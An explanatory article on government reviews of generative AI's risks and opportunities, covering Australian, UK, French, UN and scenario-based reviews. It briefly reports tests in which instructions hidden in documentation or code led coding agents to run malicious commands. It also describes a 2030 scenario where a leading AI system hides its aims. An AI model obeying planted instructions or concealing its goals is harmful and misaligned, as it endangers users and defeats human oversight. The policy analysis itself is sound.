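# How governments review the opportunities and risks of generative AI

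## What a government review of generative AI is

A government review of generative AI is a formal assessment, carried out or commissioned by a government, that sets out a question about the technology's possible benefits and harms and answers it in writing. Governments began ordering many such reviews after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers requests in fluent prose. Australia was among the first. In February 2023 its science minister asked how large language models might help or harm the country over the next two, five and ten years. Bell, Burgess and colleagues (2023) responded the following month with *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report*. By July 2026 a United Nations panel was asking much the same question about the whole world, and the systems had changed considerably.

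### The systems under review

The reviews largely share a vocabulary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines generative AI in its glossary as AI that learns patterns from existing data and uses them to make new text, pictures or recordings. A large language model (LLM) is one that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can generate, translate or summarise language. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents, predicting each next word. Its predictions are random at first and improve as the training procedure corrects its errors. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on curated material so that it behaves as they and their users want. Some reviews discuss "multimodal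 foundation models", which handle images and sound as well as text. Australian regulators use that term in *Examination of technology*, a joint working paper from the Digital Platform Regulators Forum.

Frontier AI is the narrower term. The UK government applied it to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This threshold is relative, so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear. The UK paper left out DALL·E 3, an image generator, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because neither could perform a wide enough variety of tasks. Bengio and colleagues count DALL·E 3 and the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI. They include AlphaFold 3 because researchers can adapt such models to several biological problems. Readers comparing the two documents on a topic such as biological risk should therefore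 first check which systems each one covers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine what the model produces. Open source is a stricter label that also requires things such as the code, training data and documentation, although experts disagree about exactly which. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) compares how much control proprietary and open-weight models give developers and users. With a proprietary model, outsiders have no control and the developer has the most power to prevent misuse, though the panel considers even that power insufficient. With an open-weight model, users can adapt the system and keep sensitive data local, and nobody can revoke their access. But the developer can do almost nothing about misuse, because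 others can retrain the model for malicious purposes.

AI agents, the last of the basic terms, have changed the reviewers' job. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, with little or no human oversight. In 2023 this was mostly a promise. The UK government explained that researchers built agents by wrapping a model in a "scaffold", a program that prompts the model to draw up a plan and then carry it out step by step. The best-known example, AutoGPT, often got stuck in loops. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote to accompany the discussion paper, listed the improvements agents still needed before they could do more than basic tasks alone: better accuracy, reasoning, planning, memory and self-correction.

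The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses figures from METR, an American research group that measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2024, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about 4 minutes on their own, with a success rate of around 50%. By February 2026, the task length had risen to 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months.

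Other reviews from the same year give quite different figures. The United Nations panel, also drawing on METR, shows a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024, and Bengio and colleagues put the tasks that agents can finish at about half an hour. The half-hour figure is lower mostly because it counts tasks that agents complete *reliably*, while the 12-hour figure allows failure half the time, so task lengths are hard to interpret without their success rates. The doubling times may differ because a line through two end points can easily be steeper than a trend fitted to all the models in between. GO-Science itself warns that the measure covers one kind of task and does not imply equal autonomy on others.

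Reviewers can read a chatbot's answers and judge whether they are false, biased or dangerous. With the move to agents, they also have to examine what a system does and how other people can interfere with it. The United Nations panel cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in documentation or code that widely used coding agents would read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The panel calls agentic AI a "step change" for governance. It argues that institutions designed to oversee static models, or software with a person checking each output, do not fit systems that can cause loss with no identifiable human in the loop. Reviewers in 2026 therefore have to establish what a system has permission to do, who can stop it and who is responsible for the result.

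### Risk and deep uncertainty

Reviewers can answer only some of their questions with a probability, and treating the rest as if they could be answered that way causes a lot of confusion.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Suppose a tax office takes a million calls a year, one in 10,000 comes from a fraudster using a cloned voice, one in five of these attempts succeeds, and each success costs £2,000. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2 × £2,000, or £40,000 a year. Any of these numbers may be wrong, but the office can improve them by sampling its calls and checking its losses.

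The Government Office for Science describes deep uncertainty as a condition in which outcomes, and even the range of possibilities, are unknown. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, divides it into three parts: experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to assign to its main variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. There are examples of each in generative AI.

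- **How the system works.** The United Nations panel reports that American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen relative employment fall by roughly 15%, while Danish data show effects near zero. The panel's reading is that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, which leaves a third country unsure which case resembles its own.
- **Probabilities.** When GO-Science asked experts in 2023 when the first artificial general intelligence would arrive, meaning roughly AI that equals people at nearly all cognitive tasks, the answers ran from 2025 to 2070 to never.
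- **Values.** Even with perfect foresight, people would still disagree about how much economic growth justifies how much lost work.

When a review forces a number onto such a case, its conclusion can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would avert a disaster costing £100 billion. It is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above 1%. If one expert says 2% and another says 0.1%, the average is 1.05%, so the safeguard narrowly passes, based on an estimate that neither expert holds. If a third expert joins and also says 0.1%, the average falls to 0.73% and the safeguard fails.

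Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel count this kind of disagreement, along with doubt about the model's structure, among the uncertainties that cannot be handled with probabilities. Lempert (2025) adds in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that predictions made in these conditions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The usual alternative is to set out several futures and ask how a policy would fare in each. GO-Science has done this with five scenarios for 2030 and deliberately does not estimate how likely each one is.

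The boundary is less firm in practice than in theory. GO-Science holds that collecting more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this sort, yet whether agents could do hours of useful work was an open question in 2023 and could be measured by 2026. GO-Science also calls it likely that AI systems will operate more autonomously by 2030. Bengio and colleagues use both forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It makes more sense to classify the individual claims in a review than the review as a whole.

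### Kinds of review

Governments were reviewing AI well before ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that a House of Commons committee reported on robotics and AI in 2016, a House of Lords committee followed in 2018, and an expert commission set up by the US Congress issued a long report on AI and national security in 2021. The Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". Since 2023, governments have mostly used seven kinds of review. The durations below are typical, but individual cases differ widely.

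| Kind of review | Who runs it | Evidence it uses | How long it takes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned expert report | Academics or an appointed panel | Published research, expert judgement, comments from outside readers | One month to a year | A synthesis of findings, with or without recommendations |
| Horizon scan or scenario study | A government foresight team | Early signs of change, workshops, desk research | About six months | A list of developments to watch, or several accounts of the future |
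| Public consultation | The ministry responsible for the policy | Written answers from companies, charities, researchers and the public | One to three months for answers, then months of analysis | A summary of responses and often a government reply |
| Cross-department risk assessment | A central unit working with several ministries | Departmental data, intelligence, specialists' estimates | Several months, with regular updates | A register that ranks risks and names an owner for each |
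| Parliamentary inquiry | A committee of legislators | Hearings and written submissions | Six months to a year | A report with recommendations to ministers |
| Audit | A national audit office or other independent auditor | Records, interviews, published standards | Several months to a year | A finding on whether a body has followed its rules or met its aims |
| Model testing | A government institute with technical staff | The model's behaviour on set tasks | Days to weeks for each model | Scores, a report to the developer, sometimes a public summary |

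It is hard for a review to be both fast and broad. A testing institute can find out within weeks whether one model helps with one type of cyberattack, but that test won't show how AI affects wages. Expert panels can cover wages, cyberattacks and schools together, but they take time to assemble. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, dates the resolution that created the UN panel to 26 August 2025 and the start of its members' term to 12 February 2026. The panel then produced a preliminary report in less than five months, which was less time than it had taken to find its members.

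Reviews also differ in who controls the wording. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, but the independent writing team had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. A ministry that runs a consultation writes both the questions and the summary of the answers.

### The main reviews since 2023

- **March 2023, Australia:** Bell and colleagues deliver their rapid report, which becomes public on 1 June according to Cowell Clarke's *Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's digest.
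- **May 2023, Japan:** the government's AI Strategy Council sets out the main issues in a provisional summary.
- **October 2023, United Kingdom:** ministers release the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) a week before the Bletchley summit.
- **February 2024, United Kingdom:** a House of Lords committee reports on large language models and generative AI.
- **March 2024, France:** an expert commission presents its report on the country's AI ambitions to the president.
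- **July 2024, United States:** the National Telecommunications and Information Administration weighs the risks and benefits of open-weight models.
- **January 2025, international:** independent experts publish the first full *International AI Safety Report*, outlined in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025).
- **June 2025, European Union:** the European Commission's Joint Research Centre issues an outlook report on generative AI.
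- **September 2025, United States:** the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, publishes an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- **October 2025, Canada:** the government consults the public for a month on a new national AI strategy.
- **February 2026, international:** Bengio and colleagues publish the second *International AI Safety Report*.
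- **June 2026, United Kingdom:** the Government Office for Science updates the AI scenarios it first developed in 2023.
- **July 2026, United Nations:** the 40-member scientific panel releases its preliminary report, and the United Nations (2026) announces a comprehensive one for 2027.

China nominated an adviser to the second *International AI Safety Report*, and two of the UN panel's members are Chinese.

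### What does not count as a review

A government review of generative AI is not legally binding, though a law may be based on one. The UK's 2023 discussion paper, for example, binds nobody, and its publishers state that it does not represent government policy. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a law that imposes duties on companies, and a court can enforce them.

A company's assessment of its own model does not count as a government review. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training data and test results, and in 2025 twelve companies issued or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable systems. This material can be detailed and candid, but the company chooses the question, designs the test and decides what to release, and it has a product to sell.

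In practice, it is hard to keep government reviews independent of AI developers. The United Nations panel observes that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluation methods, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, for example, state that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025 and substantially increased the risk of severe misuse, citing a press release from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The claim may well be right, but its appearance in a government document does not make it an independent finding.

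## Setting the question, the deadline and the authors

Before a review team gathers evidence, the minister or official who commissions the work decides what question the team must answer, how far ahead it should look, what it may leave out, who writes, whether the writers may recommend policies, and whether the public will see the result. The commissioner usually sets out these decisions in a letter or a short document called the terms of reference. They limit what a review can find. For example, a team that has to explain how an industry could grow faster will seldom conclude that it should grow more slowly.

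### Australia's rapid report

Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, requested the Australian report in February 2023 through the National Science and Technology Council, an advisory body. The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) convened the work with the national academies of science, of the humanities, and of technological sciences and engineering. Four professors, Genevieve Bell, Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq, led the writing, with contributions from other experts and peer review. They delivered the report on 24 March, at most 51 days after the request.

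Besides the question about opportunities and risks over two, five and ten years, Bell and colleagues had to find examples of strategies that other advanced economies had put in place since the launch of models like ChatGPT. This request was narrow, because ChatGPT was less than four months old on the day of delivery and few governments can adopt a strategy that quickly. Taken literally, it also excluded every AI law and plan older than ChatGPT.

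The authors answered that ten-year forecasts were almost impossible. iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation* quotes their reasons for caution, which were the speed of innovation, the amount of investment and the lack of technical information. The answer was honest, and the rapid progress of AI agents over the next three years supported it. But the minister did not get a third of what he had asked for, and he had good reason to ask, since a country that trains doctors or builds power stations has to plan ten years ahead. It might have been more useful to ask, for example, which policies would still make sense if AI developed much faster or much more slowly than expected. Other commissioners have shortened the horizon. The UK's security assessment of generative AI, also from 2023, looked only 18 months ahead.

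The report made no recommendations. The government published it on 1 June alongside a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI, which opened a public consultation. By then the government had had the report for 69 days, longer than the authors had taken to write it.

We can roughly estimate the effect of such a delay from the United Nations panel's finding that the length of task AI agents can manage has recently doubled every 4.6 months. At that pace, task length would already have grown by a factor of about 1.3 when a review on the Australian timetable was delivered, and 1.8 when it was published. For a review that took a year, the factor would be about six. A commissioner worried about outdated findings can therefore gain as much by publishing promptly as by hurrying the authors.

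The choice of authors also affects which subjects a report covers well. Three of the four lead authors were fellows of the humanities academy and two of the engineering academy (Bell belonged to both). The academy of the social sciences, which includes economists, was not among the conveners. ACOLA's *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023), the press statement that accompanied publication, nevertheless presented it as known that emerging technologies, including AI, "will create more jobs than any lost". The report's authors had been unwilling to make long-range forecasts of this kind. Anyone who quotes a review should check whether the line comes from the review or from an announcement about it.

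### The 100 trillion parameters

The Australian report also contains an error about the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's new model. Bell and colleagues wrote that it would have 100 trillion parameters, although in a footnote they described its size as unknown. Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and their number gives a rough idea of its size. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, so the claimed figure would make GPT-4 about 571 times larger.

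The figure goes back to August 2021, when Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (2021) described new hardware from Cerebras, an American chip company. The company's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told the magazine that "from talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters", and that it would not be ready for several years. Feldman had a commercial interest in very large models, as Cerebras was announcing machines that same week that could handle models of up to 120 trillion parameters (VentureBeat, 2021).

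A month later, an AI newsletter writer put the number in a headline as fact. According to the writer's later apology, The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, the article drew 100,000 views. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the headline number at an online meeting soon after the article appeared, but the writer did not publish a correction until April 2022. After ChatGPT's release the number spread again, mostly through posts with pictures that showed GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous GPT-4. Two of these posts reached 5 million views between them. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reproduces a typical example from 11 January 2023.

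Altman denied it again that month, two months before the Australian authors delivered their report. According to Futurism, he called the claim "complete bullshit", and Tech Monitor also reported the denial. On 15 March, the day after GPT-4 came out, Fortune (2023) repeated his remark that rumours about the model were ridiculous.

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's parameter count, and The Decoder noted that this was the first of the company's models for which it withheld the number. On 24 March, the day the Australian report was delivered, the news site Semafor put the count at one trillion. Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, lists 1.76 trillion. If these unofficial figures are roughly right, the Australian figure was between 57 and 100 times too high.

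An editor with no training in AI could have caught this. The footnote alone was reason to question the figure, and a search for the number together with Altman's name would have turned up the January denials. Arithmetic also makes the figure look doubtful. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so 100 trillion parameters take up 200 terabytes. The leading AI chips of the time held 80 gigabytes each, so OpenAI would have needed 2,500 of them just to hold one copy of the model, compared with five for GPT-3. A company could in principle run such a system, but it could hardly offer it as a chatbot to ordinary subscribers.

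Peer reviewers did not catch the mistake. They mostly read for weak arguments and missing topics, and tend to assume that somebody else has checked the numbers. The error probably did little harm to policy, because no sensible rule for schools or hospitals depends on GPT-4's parameter count. But it exaggerated the pace of progress, which the report was meant to help a minister judge.

### The Vallance review

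In the autumn of 2022 Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor and head of the UK Treasury, asked Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, how regulation could help new technologies reach the market. In a letter of 17 February, *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, Vallance (2023) restates the task as finding "opportunities and enablers for pro-innovation regulation" in sectors that could attract investment and growth. The report on digital technologies came out 26 days later, on 15 March. Generative AI was one of several subjects, along with drones, satellites, self-driving vehicles and cyber security.

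The wording of the task shaped the result. The Chancellor had not asked for an assessment of risks, and Vallance did not provide one. His four key challenges are that regulators overlap, act slowly, lack skilled staff and have little reason to take risks. None of these is a harm that the technology itself might cause, though he later addresses some harms, for instance by recommending labels for AI-generated images.

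Vallance worked with two entrepreneurs, Priya Lakhani and Matt Clifford. Clifford later wrote the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Much of the evidence came from companies. The report says the country has a "12-to-24-month window" to become one of the best places in the world to build AI companies, and cites only "engagement with industry" as its basis. It also describes the industry view as clear that regulating too early is the greater risk. This view became the ninth recommendation, that government should avoid regulating emerging digital technologies too early. Companies know a good deal about how rules affect them, but they also gain from having fewer rules, and the report offers no independent evidence that early regulation is the greater risk. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, was pleased that the recommendations included several of its members' "key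 asks".

The UK government published its response, *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance’s Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), on the same day as the report. Ministers accepted all nine recommendations but often promised less than Vallance had asked for.

| Subject | What Vallance recommended | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
| AI sandbox, where firms test products under relaxed rules | In operation within six months | Immediate talks with regulators, but no launch date |
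| Copyright and generative AI | A clear policy position, with text and data mining allowed for any purpose | A code of practice by the summer, and possibly legislation if that failed |
| Self-driving vehicles and other automated transport | Parliamentary time for a bill in the session starting that autumn | A bill "when parliamentary time allows" |
| Data protection in AI sold as a service | New guidance from the data protection regulator | Agreement in principle, with the regulator free to decide |
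| Liability for satellite operators | A variable limit by June 2023 | A consultation in June, with the change intended for early 2024 |
| Computer misuse law | A legal defence for security researchers | Further work on the merits and risks of reform |

Whether a government "accepted" a recommendation is therefore a poor measure of a review's influence. Readers can find out what a government has agreed to by comparing the verbs and dates in the two documents. The copyright row matters most for generative AI. Vallance wanted to let developers train models on publicly available work, including copyrighted work, and wanted copyright to apply to the models' output. That would have settled a conflict between AI companies and artists largely in the companies' favour. The government instead asked the Intellectual Property Office to bring both sides together and draft a code under which AI firms could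 expect a reasonable licence from rights holders.

### The French commission

France gave its reviewers more time and a much wider brief. On 19 September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, appointed what the French Government at first called a committee on generative AI, with six months to produce concrete proposals. Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, led it. They were among its 15 members, and 15 rapporteurs helped with the work. The committee submitted its report to the president on 13 March 2024, just inside the deadline, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from CASD, a French data centre for researchers.

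The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) reports 600 hearings, 23 plenary sessions and 7,000 contributors to an online consultation. The hearings took place in under six months, at a rate of more than 20 a week, so no member can have attended more than a fraction of them, and the members must have relied heavily on the rapporteurs' summaries. The members gave the text their "general approval", and the recommendations represent a majority view, but the report does not record who disagreed with what.

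In six months, the commission produced 25 recommendations, each with a lead ministry and a five-year cost, which makes the plan much easier to examine than a general call for investment. The summary puts the total at €5 billion a year, or €25 billion over five years, but the individual lines add up to €27.4 billion. The largest are €7.7 billion for a European chip industry and €5.5 billion for digital public services, so the proposals extend beyond generative AI to industrial policy and reform of the state. The English edition mistakenly prints the same text, about attracting talent, for recommendations 18 and 19, although one costs €10 million and the other €1.025 billion. The larger sum probably belongs to the commission's plan to expand public AI research.

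The commission says that it was independent of the executive and the legislature, and that its members served in a personal capacity. Its independence from industry is less clear. Its members included Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, alongside academics and a trade unionist. Mistral and Meta both published open-weight models at the time. The commission recommended support for open AI systems, a tax credit for companies that train models, and a €10 billion investment fund for French AI. There are reasonable arguments for each recommendation, and other members may have made them. But readers cannot tell how far the advice depended on who the members were, and the commission could have helped by printing members' interests beside the recommendations that affected them.

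Parliament did at least get to question both chairs. The Assemblée nationale's transcript, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), records a hearing on 26 March, less than two weeks after the chairs submitted the report.

### Speed, independence and the licence to recommend

The best argument for a fast review is that it can arrive before ministers decide. Australia had its report in time for the discussion paper. In the same month that Husic made his request, the French digital minister asked the national digital ethics committee, the CNPEN, about generative AI. CNPEN's *Systèmes d’intelligence artificielle générative* (2023) announced the committee's opinion on 5 July, 135 days after the request. The committee confined itself to ethics and had room to make separate recommendations on design, research and governance. The Australian team covered a wider range of subjects in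 well under half the time.

A short deadline leaves less time for checking and favours witnesses who are easy to reach, often companies with staff who handle such requests. A longer deadline helps only if somebody spends the extra time on verification. If a report contains 60 factual figures and each takes 20 minutes to trace to its original source, one person can check them all in 20 hours, or less than three working days, which is feasible even in a seven-week review.

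Independence is harder to secure, because the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. The 100 trillion figure was an outsider's mistake, which Mensch or LeCun would very likely have spotted at once. A panel without industry members avoids their conflicts of interest but loses their knowledge. Commissioners can get most of that knowledge by calling company experts as witnesses or asking them to check technical passages, while people with no stake in the outcome write the conclusions. This will not work for facts that companies refuse to disclose, such as the size of GPT-4.

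A review that can make recommendations is more useful to ministers, who have to act in the end. A finding such as "the effects on jobs are uncertain" gives them little help in choosing between a training scheme and a tax credit. Recommendations also let auditors check later whether the government followed them. In its report on France's national AI strategy, the French audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), sorted the recommendations that the mathematician and legislator Cédric Villani had made in a March 2018 report on AI by how far the state had taken them up. The court concluded that the first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022, had covered only part of what Villani had identified. Nobody could audit the Australian report in this way, because it made no recommendations.

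A recommendation always combines evidence with a preference. Vallance's advice on copyright followed from his evidence only if one already wanted a larger AI industry more than stronger protection for artists. The Chancellor had built that preference into the question, so Vallance was doing what he had been asked to do, but a reader who does not share it has to separate the facts from the advice. Authors who expect to recommend something may also pay more attention to evidence that supports it. An evidence-only report is easier for opposing parties to use, although its authors still have to judge which risks deserve a chapter.

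A government that has not yet decided what it wants from generative AI is probably better served by a report without recommendations, as Australia was in early 2023. Once ministers have publicly stated an aim, they can reasonably ask for proposals, each with its cost and a separate account of the supporting evidence. In both cases, ministers should commit to a publication date before they know the findings, because delaying a report is much more tempting once they know its contents are awkward.

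## Scanning the horizon and building scenarios

The Australian academies declined to forecast generative AI ten years ahead, but a government can prepare for the future without a forecast. Foresight teams usually begin with a horizon scan, a systematic search for early signs of change, and then build scenarios, coherent accounts of possible futures that officials can use to test a policy. The UK's Government Office for Science has produced two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. It drafted the first in 2023 for the Bletchley summit and released the second in June 2026, so we can check the first against three years of events.

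### Collecting and ranking signals

Horizon scanners read research papers, company announcements, patents, news reports and online forums. They write a short note on each signal, recording what happened, who reported it and what it might change. Then they group the notes that suggest the same development and ask specialists to rate each group for importance and uncertainty. Important developments that are fairly certain become planning assumptions, while the team builds its scenarios from the important but uncertain ones, called critical uncertainties. The team keeps a separate list of wildcards, which are events that look unlikely but would upset every plan.

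The right way to rank signals depends on what the ranking is for. Suppose a panel scores three groups of signals from 1 to 5. "Leading models will improve" gets 5 for importance and 1 for uncertainty, "free models may catch up" gets 4 and 4, and "the public may tire of chatbots" gets 2 and 4. Multiplying the two scores gives 5, 16 and 8, which puts the most important development last. That order is right for choosing scenarios, since everybody already expects better models, but it would be a very poor one for deciding what to prepare for.

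The Government Office for Science's team gathered its evidence between April and September 2023, according to *Future risks of frontier AI*. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the team sorted that evidence. The team treated four developments as fairly certain: leading models would improve, a few companies would stay at or near the front, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and online services would build in more machine learning. It also listed 27 narrower uncertainties, which it grouped into five broader ones, and wildcards such as the theft of the leading company's models and an AI that outperforms all humans at every task.

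Only some of the signals in that evidence matched later developments. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell for three months in a row in mid-2023, but by October 2025 the chatbot had about 800 million weekly users. An unverified memo, apparently from a Google engineer, warned that open-source models were catching up fast, and by 2026 GO-Science put the gap between a closed model and an open-weight equivalent at around three months. An unverified blog post described AutoGPT, an agent prone to getting stuck in loops, building an app on its own, and agents have since improved greatly.

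The two weakest sources therefore pointed to the largest changes, while the web traffic figures, which were much easier to verify, were misleading. A team that kept only well-supported signals would have kept the traffic figures and discarded the other two. It is better to record each signal's reliability than to exclude the less reliable ones.

### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

Over 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed to the 2023 scenarios. Of the 29 outside experts whom GO-Science names, six worked at Google DeepMind. The five critical uncertainties were:

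- **Capability:** what AI systems can do.
- **Ownership, access and constraints:** who controls the systems, who can use them, and whether chips or data run short.
- **Safety:** whether systems behave as intended and people can keep control of them.
- **Level and distribution of use:** how far people and businesses adopt AI.
- **Geopolitical context:** whether countries cooperate.

For each uncertainty, the team wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome was systems that only respond to requests, under human oversight. The high outcome was an early artificial general intelligence that could act without human input, including in the physical world. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations.

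The team then used morphological analysis, a method that lists every combination of outcomes and removes those that contradict themselves. Experts look at two outcomes at a time and ask whether both could be true, so they do not have to study all 32 futures. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four possible pairings of outcomes, which makes 40 judgements. Each rejected pairing rules out eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can each still have either of two outcomes.

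Here is how a few rejections add up. The experts told GO-Science that global cooperation fits best with controlled access, that high capability fits best with controlled access and weaker safety, and that strong safety fits best with heavy use. Suppose a strict team rejects the opposite pairings one after another:

1. High cooperation with open access: 32 combinations fall to 24.
2. Open access with high capability: 24 fall to 20.
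3. High capability with strong safety: 20 fall to 16.
4. Strong safety with low use: 16 fall to 13.

The later steps remove fewer than eight because earlier steps have already removed some of the same combinations. GO-Science also ended up with 13, but the match is a coincidence, because these four rules would have thrown out four of the five scenarios it later published. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, for example, has the highest possible score for capability and 4 out of 5 for safety. GO-Science evidently drew the line between "unusual" and "impossible" somewhere else. Its methodology chapter gives the number of combinations that survived but not the pairings it rejected, so outsiders cannot check the step that made most of the cuts.

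The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the same method for its own AI scenarios and did explain several of its rejections, so readers can dispute them. It reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, so rejecting any pair of answers removes 128. It ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research because it doubted that governments would otherwise make AI a security priority. It also held that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of all its rivals while the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Read literally, this rule excludes a future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone else, because both conditions would then be true. The centre left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale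 misuse because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it found that combination implausible.

GO-Science's experts finally voted on the 13 survivors and helped to choose five that were sufficiently "diverse and interesting". The team turned these into stories and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** open-source developers release powerful agents that cause accidents and help attackers.
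- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** narrow but capable systems replace workers, and the public turns against them.
- **AI "Wild West":** many moderately capable systems compete, and criminals use them freely.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** a company launches what it calls an artificial general intelligence, and nobody can test it fully.
- **AI Disappoints:** progress slows and investors leave.

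The scenarios included turning points for 2025, which we can now check. In the Wild West, authoritarian states sold capable, cheap AI services abroad, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. In the Knife's Edge, a technical breakthrough calmed fears of a plateau. Developers did find one, but it was a way of training models to reason before they answer, not the new architecture in the scenario. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a shortage of data centres pushed companies towards narrow systems, whereas the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 and kept building general ones. Overall, 2025 looked like a mixture of the Wild West and the Knife's Edge. GO-Science had said that the real future would probably mix elements of all five scenarios, which is sensible but makes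 them almost impossible to prove wrong.

### What the public made of the first set

GO-Science and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, also commissioned the research company Thinks to bring together 32 members of the public in three locations. Each person attended one workshop face to face and another online. They ranked safety, capability, use and constraints by importance, discussed the five scenarios and then revisited their rankings.

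The participants agreed that safety came first. They regarded job losses as inevitable, worried that older people would struggle to retrain, and found the risks much easier to imagine than the benefits. Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, which one participant liked because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Some were willing to accept wasted investment to avoid the other four scenarios.

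This preference is weaker evidence than it looks. GO-Science had deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario, so participants chose between four alarming futures and a dull one. The facilitators explained the omission, but participants still had no favourable scenario to choose. The organisers also redefined "constraints" to include regulation, so participants who welcomed constraints were partly welcoming laws, not just a shortage of chips. Finally, each person made up about 3% of the sample, which is large enough to show the reasons people give but too small to show how common those reasons are. GO-Science acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked. For the 2026 update, it relied on desk research, expert workshops and peer review.

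### The 2026 update

GO-Science published the new set on 15 June 2026, having worked with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry. It kept the five uncertainties largely as they were and added labour displacement, which had previously been part of the question about use. It moved shortages of chips and data under capability, and renamed safety "security" and use "adoption". GO-Science gives these scores in its scenario narratives:

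| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Progress slows after 2028, and AI disrupts less than people expected |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Progress slows, but cheap open-weight models spread, and so do attacks |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | AI can do most remote work, people still supervise it, and the economy booms |
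| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI beats experts at nearly everything, and the leading system hides its aims |

Adding up the scores in a row would be meaningless, because a high score is good for security but bad for displacement. The numbers also need checking against the text, since Slow Burn scores 2 for access in an annex but 3 in the narrative.

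Scoring displacement separately from adoption was a good decision, because a single score for AI use would have made two different labour markets look alike. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption. But Augmented Growth scores 2 for displacement, because firms mostly use AI to produce more with the staff they have, while Take-Off scores 5, because most firms automate jobs. The Centre for Future Generations dropped job loss from its core factors because it follows largely from what AI systems can do. That keeps the factors more independent but makes them less suited to a labour ministry.

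The extra detail makes the combinations harder to check. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 15,625 combinations, and reading them at one minute each would take a person about 260 hours, or seven working weeks. Checking pairs by hand is still possible, since 15 pairs of uncertainties with 25 combinations of scores each require 375 judgements, or about 12 hours at two minutes each. But rejecting a pairing now removes only 625 combinations, or 4% of the total, compared with 25% in 2023, and a computer would have to list those that remain. The judgements are also harder. Most experts could say whether high capability rules out low use, but few would agree on whether a 3 for capability rules out a 2 for adoption. GO-Science reports no new count of combinations for 2026. It started from its earlier scenarios, rewrote all of them and replaced one.

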